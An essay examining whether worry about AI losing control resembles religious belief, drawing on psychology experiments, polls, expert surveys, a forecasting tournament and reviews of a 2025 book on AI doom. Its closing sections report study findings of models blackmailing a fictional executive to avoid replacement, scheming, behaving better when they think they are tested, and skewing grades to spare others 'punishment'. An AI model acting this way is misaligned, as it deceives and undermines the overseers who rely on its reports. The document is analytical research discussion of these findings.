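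Compensatory control theory can account for optimism, certain doom and political activism, so it risks explaining any result. Researchers could avoid this by stating their predictions in advance. They could weaken some participants' sense of control, check that it had fallen, and then ask all participants how far they agreed with each belief in the table. If agreement rose for the protective superintelligence but not for the uncertain danger, the theory would have passed this test. If agreement rose for the uncertain danger, critics of AI safety would have their first good experimental evidence, and the result would count somewhat against compensatory control theory.

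### Belief in progress

The closest experiments concern optimism. In *Yes we can*, Rutjens, van Harreveld and van der Pligt (2010) tested whether people who lack control put their faith in progress. In two experiments, participants who lacked control disagreed more strongly with an essay arguing that human progress is an illusion. Airline passengers in flight, who can do nothabout the plane, showed the same pattern when compared with people on the ground. In a final experiment, people with less control were more willing to invest in research aimed at progress. They also preferred high-tech solutions to environmental problems and believed more firmly in both scientific and moral progress.

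A related article, *Step by step*, explains why science, like God or the government, could give people a sense of order. They can find it in science and in the idea of progress even if nobody is directing either. Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" is a nearly ideal example because it presents the future as good and governed by a law. Andreessen's manifesto, with its long list of problems it says technology will solve, would also suit a reader who felt powerless.

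Compensatory control theory thus explains optimism about AI better than it explains alarm, so anyone who uses it to debunk safety researchers should first apply it to accelerationists. But the evidence is too weak to debunk either group. The *Yes we can* experiments belong to the same line of research as those that Hoogeveen, van Elk and their colleagues could not reproduce. The comparison of airline passengers is more realistic, but the researchers couldn't choose who flew, and people who fly may have trusted technology more to begin with.

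Terror management theory gives a similar result. It holds that people cope with knowing they will die by strengthening their faith in the worldview of their culture, which will outlast them. *Things will get better* (Rutjens et al., 2009) reports three experiments on whether belief in progress protects people against anxiety about death in this way. Epstein suggests that fear of death lies behind Silicon Valley's hopes, and uploading would be a more literal escape from death than any worldview. Human extinction would destroy the culture along with the person, so the theory gives people who fear death a reason to reject warnings about AI. The evidence for the theory is also disputed. Czepluch and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis of 64 studies in which reminders of death made people conform more to their group's norms, but the effect shrank after corrections for publication bias and selective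 analysis.

Optimism can also do practical harm if it makes people complacent. *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014) reports four experiments in which descriptions of science as advancing rapidly made people less inclined to act in environmentally friendly ways. There seems less point in acting if society will soon be able to control the problem. Similarly, a person who reads that researchers are close to solving alignment may see no need to regulate AI. This extrapolates from environmental behaviour to a very different subject, but it is consistent with the direction of the experiments' findings.

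### AI anxiety and the end of the world

Psychologists have also measured anxiety about AI directly, mostly with one-time questionnaires. These cover worries about losing a job or learning to use the technology, and some also include fear of a revolt by machines. On those, anyone who thinks machines might revolt scores as more anxious by definition, so the score can't be used to show that anxiety caused the belief. Some questionnaires also count "sociotechnical blindness", Johnson and Verdicchio's name for overlooking the people behind a machine, as a type of AI anxiety. If someone reports both a general lack of control and a fear of AI at the same time, either could have led to the other, or something else, such as a year of reading alarming news, could have produced both.

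In *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), Matthew Billet and colleagues studied a broader set of beliefs. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, two kinds of Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third believed that the world would end in their lifetime. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that by "the end of the world" some people meant human extinction, some the collapse of civilisation, and some its transformation into a utopia.

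UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* lists the five parts of such beliefs that the team measured: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much influence the person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each participant then answered questions about one of five groups of risks, chosen at random. The technological group included both AI and disinformation. About 280 people would have answered questions about that group, so the study's findings about AI are much less precise than its total sample suggests, and they don't isolate the fear of losing control.

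People who thought the world would end soon saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget. People who thought humans would cause the end also saw more danger, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support action to prevent disaster. Petrova (2026) points out in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards* that all these findings are correlations.

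If people who expect the world to end soon also rate economic, environmental and technological dangers as more severe, some of them may fear AI because they expect catastrophe in general. That would be an off-track influence, since they would have been just as worried about AI if it were safe. But worry about AI or nuclear war could equally persuade people that the end is near. The links remained when Billet's team also controlled for conspiratorial thinking, religious fundamentalism and neuroticism, a personality trait that includes a tendency to be anxious. An anxious temperament therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, although neuroticism isn't the same as feeling a loss of control.

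The results also weaken the case for treating religious and secular expectations of doom as a single phenomenon. Most participants, whatever their religion, thought humans would play some part in humanity's fate. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were the most likely to expect a divine cause and tended to see the end as a step towards something better. Nonreligious people expected neither a divine cause nor a better future, and thought the end was further away. Concern about losing control of AI again looks most like the secular fear of climate change or nuclear war, because it involves human causes and a bad ending.

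One of Billet's remarks fits the control-anxiety account. He told DW that people can tolerate distressing threats if they believe both that their own actions matter and that a utopia will follow. Some safety researchers and many accelerationists hold both beliefs, which may ease their distress. But Billet was describing how people cope with a threat, and such beliefs can help someone cope with a danger they discovered in some other way.

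People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing were more tolerant of risk, as one might guess, but they were also more willing to support extreme action against that risk, which puzzled the researchers. A field in which people's answers are still this surprising can't yet support a confident theory of the AI safety community.

### If the effect were real

Suppose that future experiments find a dependable effect after all, and that contrary to the theory it makes people more afraid of AI. It would still account for only some of the fear. Van Elk and Lodder's corrected correlation of 0.186 corresponds to a shift of about 0.38 standard deviations. Imagine, with an invented starting figure, that 20 out of every 100 people who feel in control believe AI could escape its makers. If opinions follow a bell curve and a loss of control pushes everyone by that amount, the figure among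 people who feel powerless would be about 32. Of those 32,

20 would have believed it anyway, and

12 would believe it because they felt powerless.

Even in this group, then, the explanatory claim would be false of most believers. An observer could not tell which 12 it was true of without asking what had persuaded each of them. Some of the 12 might also have found good reasons since, and dismissing their belief because of its origin would then be the genetic fallacy. The example also favors the critics, because it assumes that a feeling researchers induce for a few minutes has the same effect on a conviction held for years.

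Control anxiety might have more influence on the remedies people choose. Kay and colleagues suggest that people who feel powerless look for a powerful protector. Someone frightened by AI might then be too quick to trust a government agency, or a company that promises to build a good superintelligence before a rival builds a bad one. Proposals to give anyone sweeping powers over AI are worth checking for this bias, which could affect even an engineer who is right about the danger.

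People can also be anxious because they are in danger. Whitson and Galinsky mention a study in which parachutists were more likely to see an imaginary figure in visual noise just before a jump, when they faced a real danger, than they were earlier. They also describe the fishermen of the Trobriand Islands in the Pacific, who have far more rituals for the deep sea, with its sudden storms, than for shallow water. A psychologist could explain the rituals as a way of coping with a lack of control, but that explanation would not show that the storms were imaginary or that the deep sea was safe.

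## Who fears losing control of AI, and what changes their minds

Experiments on control anxiety don't show who worries about AI. Critics who compare the worry to a religion often assume that it belongs to a small subculture. Wennerberg writes that very few "normies" outside the "rationalist-adjacent" community take the prophets of doom very seriously. He asked at a book talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, why campaigners against extinction and campaigners against data centres had so little in common, and the audience laughed. If the rest of the public would laugh too, the concern could well be a creed held by one group.

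### Polls of the public

The polling firm Public First surveyed Americans online for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Hubinger's estimate had made the news. It found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought this almost certain and 46% who saw a large or moderate risk. Another 15% saw a small risk, 7% saw none and the rest gave no answer, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report in Chinese from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Landymore (2026) covered the poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, a title that overstates the result, because a person can call a 5% chance a moderate risk without feeling terrified.

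Other pollsters have asked about the same fear in different words. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) measured concern, while *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a question about likelihood. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, added a condition to its question.

| Poll | People asked | Subject of the question | Answer |
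|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Americans, online, 13–15 September 2026 | The risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% moderate or greater |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
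| Future of Life Institute | Americans, 2025 | Significant harm to humanity from advanced AI "if developed without proper safeguards" | Half said very likely |

One person could give all the majority answers without contradicting themselves. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might reasonably call it a moderate risk, feel somewhat concerned, and deny that it is likely. The condition about safeguards makes agreement easier, since even someone who trusts engineers to provide them can say yes. Timing may also matter, because Jain's voters answered before the September warnings. But when Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, the answers hardly changed between March and September, so news coverage probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 27% and 73%.

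The public's concern is also broader than the safety community's. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Even so, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In an October Associated Press poll, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

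Wennerberg is therefore wrong if he means that ordinary people reject the idea, but he has a point if he means that they don't take it very seriously. Only 6% of Jain's voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Wennerberg finds it strange that safety researchers can talk calmly about a 10% chance of extinction, when he would be out of his mind. Millions of voters seem just as calm, so this reaction is not limited to people who read a lot of rationalist blogs.

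### Party, religion and age

In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more concerned than liberals about AI ending humanity, at 45% to 42%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Concern has since risen to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. A gap this new is hard to explain by anything permanent in liberal or conservative thought, and many conservatives are still concerned. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities in both parties, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI, although people can want regulation for reasons unrelated to losing control.

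The gap may exist because liberals and conservatives trust different people. The consultancy Engagious (2026) told voters to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Both worried and unworried voters supported the six policies Engagious tested, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

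Religion seems to matter little to how much people worry about AI. Clearer Thinking surveyed Americans about 16 AI-related worries in October 2025, according to the technical report by Travis M. Political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. Spirituality and being a woman were the only noticeable predictors, and the whole statistical model explained just 8% of the variation between people. The worries ranged from discrimination to the suffering of AI systems, so the survey doesn't isolate the fear of losing control. Still, if that fear were mainly a religious impulse, spirituality would probably predict concern about AI better than it did.

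Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports from a June survey that young adults are becoming more worried about AI in daily life. In an older YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them, so ignorance of the technology doesn't obviously explain the worry. But frequent users may also read more about AI, and that could worry them more than using it does.

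### What the make-up of effective altruism shows

Effective altruists look rather different from this worried public. In the movement's own 2024 survey 70% leaned left, 68.8% were male and 75% were white, with an average age of 32.4, according to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. These figures don't cover religious belief. If the concern belonged to this movement, most worried people would have to be members or followers of it. But the United States has roughly 270 million adults, and

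0.63 × 270 million ≈ 170 million

of them see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Effective altruists number in the thousands.

That doesn't show that the public reached its view independently. Effective altruists have funded much of the research and campaigning on AI risk, and many of them work at the leading AI companies, whose warnings make headlines. A poll cannot show whether people got the idea from such warnings or already had it.

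Outsiders have reason to ask what such a narrow group may have overlooked. Young, highly educated men with similar politics may share blind spots, and Silva's finding that hardly any safety papers mention race suggests one. But specialists are seldom a cross-section of the public. Most people who can read a seismograph have a degree in geology, and that doesn't make their findings about earthquakes wrong. The movement's make-up matters most where its members hold a large share of the important jobs, as they may on some companies' safety teams, because fewer people there could catch a shared mistake.

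### What AI researchers think

In a large survey of researchers published in 2024 by the group AI Impacts, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of AI progress ending in catastrophe above 10%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites this result but warns that figures even a few years old may no longer hold.

Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning to find out why experts disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom had been on the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. People who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of which beliefs go together than of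 how common they are.

The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements and did not fit neatly into a group of believers or unbelievers.

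Field also asked how well respondents knew technical ideas such as instrumental convergence, the theory that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% thought people could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

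Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the cause could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. Someone who can explain transubstantiation is more likely than average to be a Catholic, but the explanation need not be what converted them. A critic could see the terms used in that research as the catechism of the AI safety community, many of whose members learned them from one another.

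In an experiment by Field, respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned of danger from AI or other technologies, including one by Stuart Russell and a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, while the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different passages had similar effects. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether knowledge affects people's views, but the result doesn't support the hope that sceptics would change their minds if they saw the arguments. One respondent dismissed the assigned passage as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". However, 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, although most were unfamiliar with the theory that predicts them, so people can evidently reach that belief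 without learning the community's vocabulary.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to persuade one another. In its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Scott Alexander later suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk. By then the institute had already run a second project, in April and May 2023, with a smaller and more committed group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

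The researchers used a method they called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would bring their views closer. They chose 22 people for their opposing views and asked each for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse of population or the economy lasting at least a million years. The table gives each group's median.

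| | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 safety researchers and other specialists | 9 superforecasters and 2 specialists |
| Probability at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Probability at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Hours spent | 31 | 80 |

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, paid for the project. Its staff and other effective altruists recommended many of the worried participants. The sceptics read material making the case for concern, and most of them questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent and had to summarise the opponent's views. By the end both groups could give the other side's best arguments much as their opponents would have, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they still disagreed.

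Debate explained little of even this small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

### The questions that divided them

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. Suppose that Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. For her beliefs to be consistent, her estimate if it doesn't must be about 15.7%, because

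0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

Whatever happens, she will learn something. The next table gives the median answers to six of the real questions. "Risk if so" means the probability of catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried | Chance: sceptics | Risk if so: worried | Risk if so: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
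| At least three of five well-known alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| The US government requires testing before release | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |

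The first question did most to bring the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. If evaluators found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. If they had not found them by the end of 2030, the median worried participant's estimate would fall to about 23%. The question about alignment researchers would be the most divisive, because a change in the researchers' views would reassure the worried group but not affect the sceptics. The two groups made very different predictions about compulsory testing, but the answer would not change the typical participant's estimate of the risk in either group.

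Most of these questions stay open until 2030, but the sceptics in the 2022 tournament have already proved too cautious about how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that both groups had greatly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to results that AI went on to achieve. This is a good reason to trust them less about the speed of AI progress. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the sceptics in the 2023 project gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, but doubted that it would then kill everyone.

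### Was either side dogmatic?

Both groups' medians moved by a fifth in eight weeks. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. A critic who compares safety researchers to religious believers because they held firm would have to say the same of the superforecasters.

Arithmetic explains some of this firmness. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Participants had also met many of the arguments before, and conversation gave them few new facts about AI. When the facts did change, as with the political reaction to GPT-4, some worried participants revised their estimates within weeks. They had often predicted that new policies would make little difference to their estimates, so people may be poor judges of what will change their minds.

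A more troubling sign is that each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the worried group it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. This could reflect loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expected people whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only for good reasons. Both explanations predict the same answers, so the study cannot show which is right.

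A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary argued that safety researchers have more reason to be biased than superforecasters. If safety researchers are right, the reader wrote, they are among the most important people in history, and stories of salvation and damnation offer a "quasi-religious sense of meaning". Superforecasters would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%. The reader also thought that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. This is reasonable, but those records mostly concern political events within two years, and nobody has shown that the skill extends to new technology over 80 years.

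The two groups also started from different pictures of the problem. Sceptics listed the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants listed the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are five such steps and each has a 50% chance. The probability that all five happen is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

The sceptics use their list to estimate the chance of extinction, while the worried group uses its list to estimate the chance of survival. The same method leads them to opposite conclusions, and more debate about any single step would not have settled which list the participants should use.

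The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The sceptics accepted that AI could be dangerous, but most thought that the danger was centuries away, and that theoretical arguments were no substitute for seeing an AI do something dangerous.

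## The dispute over whether forecasts of AI doom can be tested

The superforecasters who spent eight weeks arguing with safety researchers wanted to see an AI do something dangerous before they gave much weight to theory. Some critics suspect that no evidence would change the safety researchers' minds. Cegłowski complained in 2016 that nobody could yet test ideas about AI risk by experiment. Others repeated the complaint after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. If no evidence could overturn their belief, the comparison with religion is right in an important respect, because people who would keep a belief whatever the evidence would keep it even if it were false.

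### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares argue roughly as follows.

1. Companies will build a superintelligence if nobody stops them. Some of their leaders say they intend to, and they expect large profits. A review in Lawfare adds two more of the book's reasons: AI can speed up AI research, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones. *The Problem*, MIRI's own short statement of the case, puts the most weight on the claim that progress will not stop at the human level.
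2. Developers grow an AI instead of designing it. They adjust an enormous set of numbers until the AI behaves well in training, and nobody can read off from those numbers what it wants.
3. Its wants will therefore differ from the ones its makers intended. Evolution selected people for having children, and they ended up loving ice cream.
4. An AI much cleverer than people could kill them all, and probably would, as a side effect of pursuing something else.
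5. Developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to win a fight. The methods must then work at the first attempt on one that is strong enough.

Yudkowsky has put the odds of extinction at 99.5%, and Soares says "above 95 percent". Soares objects to the word "risk" because people in a car heading for a cliff wouldn't talk about gravity risk. Both want a worldwide ban, which governments would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary. Few people in the field are so sure. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI why he should fund it instead of its better-connected rivals. MIRI's answer was "moral clarity", whereas most people in AI safety, including Alexander, are uncertain and confused. Refuting Yudkowsky and Soares's book would therefore do little to weaken the case for a 10% risk.

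The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also leaves out a condition about how the superintelligence is built. A sympathetic reader complains in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares slide between claiming that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence and claiming that everyone dies if anyone builds it with techniques like today's. The second claim is more modest and easier to investigate, because researchers can already study today's techniques.

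### Two worldviews

Sigal Samuel, who writes about AI for Vox, found the book compelling as she read it, then found its opponents compelling too. She trained in philosophy and can usually tell which of two arguments is stronger, but this time she felt as if she were looking at the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (2025), she concludes that the two camps have different worldviews. She uses the term to mean a set of foundational assumptions, evidence and methods for interpreting it, ways of making predictions, and values. These parts interlock in a single story, so a reader who finds the story convincing may overlook a faulty part.

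The rival story is that AI is a normal technology, like electricity. On this view, society will adapt to it, and safety research and sensible rules will prevent catastrophe. Samuel finds this story just as all-embracing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who proposed it, would probably agree. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, quotes their aim of "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition".

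Samuel's headline is less even-handed than her essay, since it mentions only the doomers and accuses them of selling something. *The philosophy to shrimp pipeline*, a Vox newsletter, introduced the same essay with a headline that left out that accusation. People with a worldview can still make arguments, and the five steps above are one. Samuel herself advises picking each story apart. She reports, for example, Yudkowsky's hope that a friendly superintelligence will one day help humanity settle other galaxies. Someone who finds that hope absurd can remove it without changing any of the five steps.

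The journalist Kelsey Piper examined the premises of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025). She knows and likes Yudkowsky and has argued with him for years. She mentions in a note that *The New York Times* said the book "reads like a Scientology manual", but she thinks the only question worth a reader's time is whether its central claim is true. She finds three premises that they argue for and two that they mostly assume.

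| Premise | In the book | Piper's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to | Argued | True. Five-year-olds cannot outwit a parent, and people could not outwit such an AI |
| It would almost certainly want something that destroys us as a side effect | Argued | Unproved. Training often goes wrong, but an AI gives the right answer to 2 + 2 every time |
| All existing plans to prevent this will fail | Argued | Unproved. Researchers understand the dangers much better than they did five years ago |
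| Nobody can soon build a superintelligence that lacks long-term goals | Assumed | Most intelligent disagreement is about this. Companies might just build a much better ChatGPT |
| Waiting for more warning signs makes no sense | Assumed | Unproved. It would follow if a company might reach superintelligence overnight, but that is the weakest part of the case |

Piper nevertheless thinks that governments should ban companies from building a superintelligence, because the companies are gambling with humanity's future and have no right to take that risk. Other reviewers were harsher. Collier's *More Was Possible* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't fully explain some of their premises, and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* asks for extraordinary evidence and says they offer a chain of thought experiments instead. These reviewers think the case is incomplete, and more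 argument or evidence could complete it.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could show it to be false. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fails this test. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and a ban on advanced AI could ruin it. They acknowledge in their first sentence that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. Their stake is a reason to check their argument carefully but not to reject it, and the same standard applies to safety researchers.

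Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about the AIs that already exist. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. An online appendix to the book lists six kinds of evidence for "alien drives": a Claude model that blackmailed and schemed, models that let a person die in an invented scenario, a model that cheated on coding tasks, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and chatbots that drew people into delusion or suicide. Barnett and colleagues answer that none of this is alien, because people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use AI every day without finding it plotting to kill everyone.

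Yudkowsky and Soares don't find an AI's friendliness reassuring, because developers trained it "over and over and over until it said that sort of thing". Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could dismiss any behaviour this way. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but the idea is silly without specific evidence. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models and that the pair have since maintained that each new finding was compatible with their theory all along.

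They call this method "more theology than science", and they define the comparison more carefully than most critics do. They mean that Yudkowsky and Soares build elaborate theories about ideal, immensely powerful beings, support them with long chains of abstract reasoning, explain them through parables, and arrive at a choice between salvation and extinction. They don't mean that the book is wrong or sounds religious, and they wouldn't call belief in a flat Earth theological, because it starts from something people observe. They also warn against dismissing the two men as religious leaders without considering their arguments.

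Two of their complaints conflict, however. They say the theory makes no predictions about present systems, but also that it "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting murder and that the six examples are evidence against this. If the examples are evidence against the theory, it is falsifiable and may be false. The second complaint is more useful because it gives researchers something to investigate.

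Bayes' rule helps to explain the dispute about cookies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trained model acts in a friendly way 99% of the time if it shares its makers' aims, and 95% of the time if it has merely learned the part. Seeing it act in a friendly way multiplies the odds that it shares those aims by

0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04,

which is almost no change. A million friendly conversations add less than one might expect, because the same training produced all of them. The colleague differs in that nobody has selected her for seeming harmless, and few office workers are poisoners. Yudkowsky and Soares think that most of the goals that could produce friendly behaviour would be disastrous in a superintelligence, so they start out pessimistic. Barnett and colleagues start from how seldom anyone finds a hidden motive. Polite conversation cannot settle which starting point is right. Researchers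 need situations in which a model that has learned the part would behave differently from one that shares its makers' aims.

Barnett and colleagues also argue against the third step of the case. Evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains an AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think it is more like a child's upbringing than like evolution, and a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. If they are right, developers mostly get what they train for, a prediction that differs from the one Yudkowsky and Soares make.

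### What anyone can test before a catastrophe

The book's central claim is falsifiable in principle. If a company builds a superintelligence with today's methods and people survive, Yudkowsky was almost certainly wrong. Someone who put the risk at 10% would hardly have to reconsider, because that person expected survival anyway. After such an outcome, the odds would shift towards the 10% view and away from Yudkowsky's by a factor of

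0.90 / 0.005 = 180.

His near-certainty, which critics take as a sign of faith, makes his forecast easier to refute than a cautious one. But the result would come too late to be useful. Nobody can collect on a bet about extinction, but people can bet on what happens before it. A critic who reposted the Mechanize essay offered to bet up to $10,000 against forecasts that AI will soon transform the world.

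Other sciences also study events that researchers can't test directly. Climatologists can't observe whether smoke from a nuclear war would darken the sky, so they check parts of their models against large forest fires. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Barnett and colleagues, one reader defended similarly indirect reasoning about AI, arguing that if a person can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, a model more capable than that person might think of it too. Some dangerous behaviour may not appear until models are very capable, and when researchers provoke it earlier, critics call the experiment artificial. The reader is right that a logical argument can be evidence. But if a theory predicts bad behaviour only in machines that don't exist yet, good behaviour in current ones doesn't support it, and bad behaviour should count as weak support at most.

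The two theories do make different predictions about current and near-future models:

- If developers cannot control what an AI ends up wanting, training should keep producing behaviour that nobody asked for. If they mostly get what they train for, it should become rarer as they correct it.
- On the pessimistic theory, a model with a task to finish should sometimes get round the rules or the people in its way.
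- Good behaviour that is only a performance should weaken when a model thinks that nobody is testing it, whereas real good character should carry over to new situations.

The last prediction is the hardest to test, because a model may recognise the test. The invented scenario on the book's list came from an Anthropic study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which models discovered that an executive planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it thought it was in a test. The study supports the pessimists, since the model behaved better when it believed it was being tested. But the researchers had deliberately left it with few other options, so the figures don't show how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

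Another experiment gives some comfort. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, taught the model o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert misbehaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests unlike those used in training. Barnett and colleagues would expect this result. They make the same point about the models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which they say became far more obedient as OpenAI noticed problems and fixed them. But the researchers also found that models misbehaved less when they recognised that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

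A third finding comes from a critic of the book. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must come to want things. When its author republished the review, he added an Anthropic result that seemed to count against his argument, something critics say believers never do. In the experiment, models had to grade transcripts. When the instructions said that a bad grade would bring "punishment" for whoever wrote the transcript, the models gave good grades about 74% of the time. When good grades brought the punishment, the figure fell to 3%. The models apparently let a preference about the consequences override the grading task. The preference looks kind, which fits "human drives" better than alien ones, but an overseer who needs honest grades has a problem either way.

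### Real break-ins during tests

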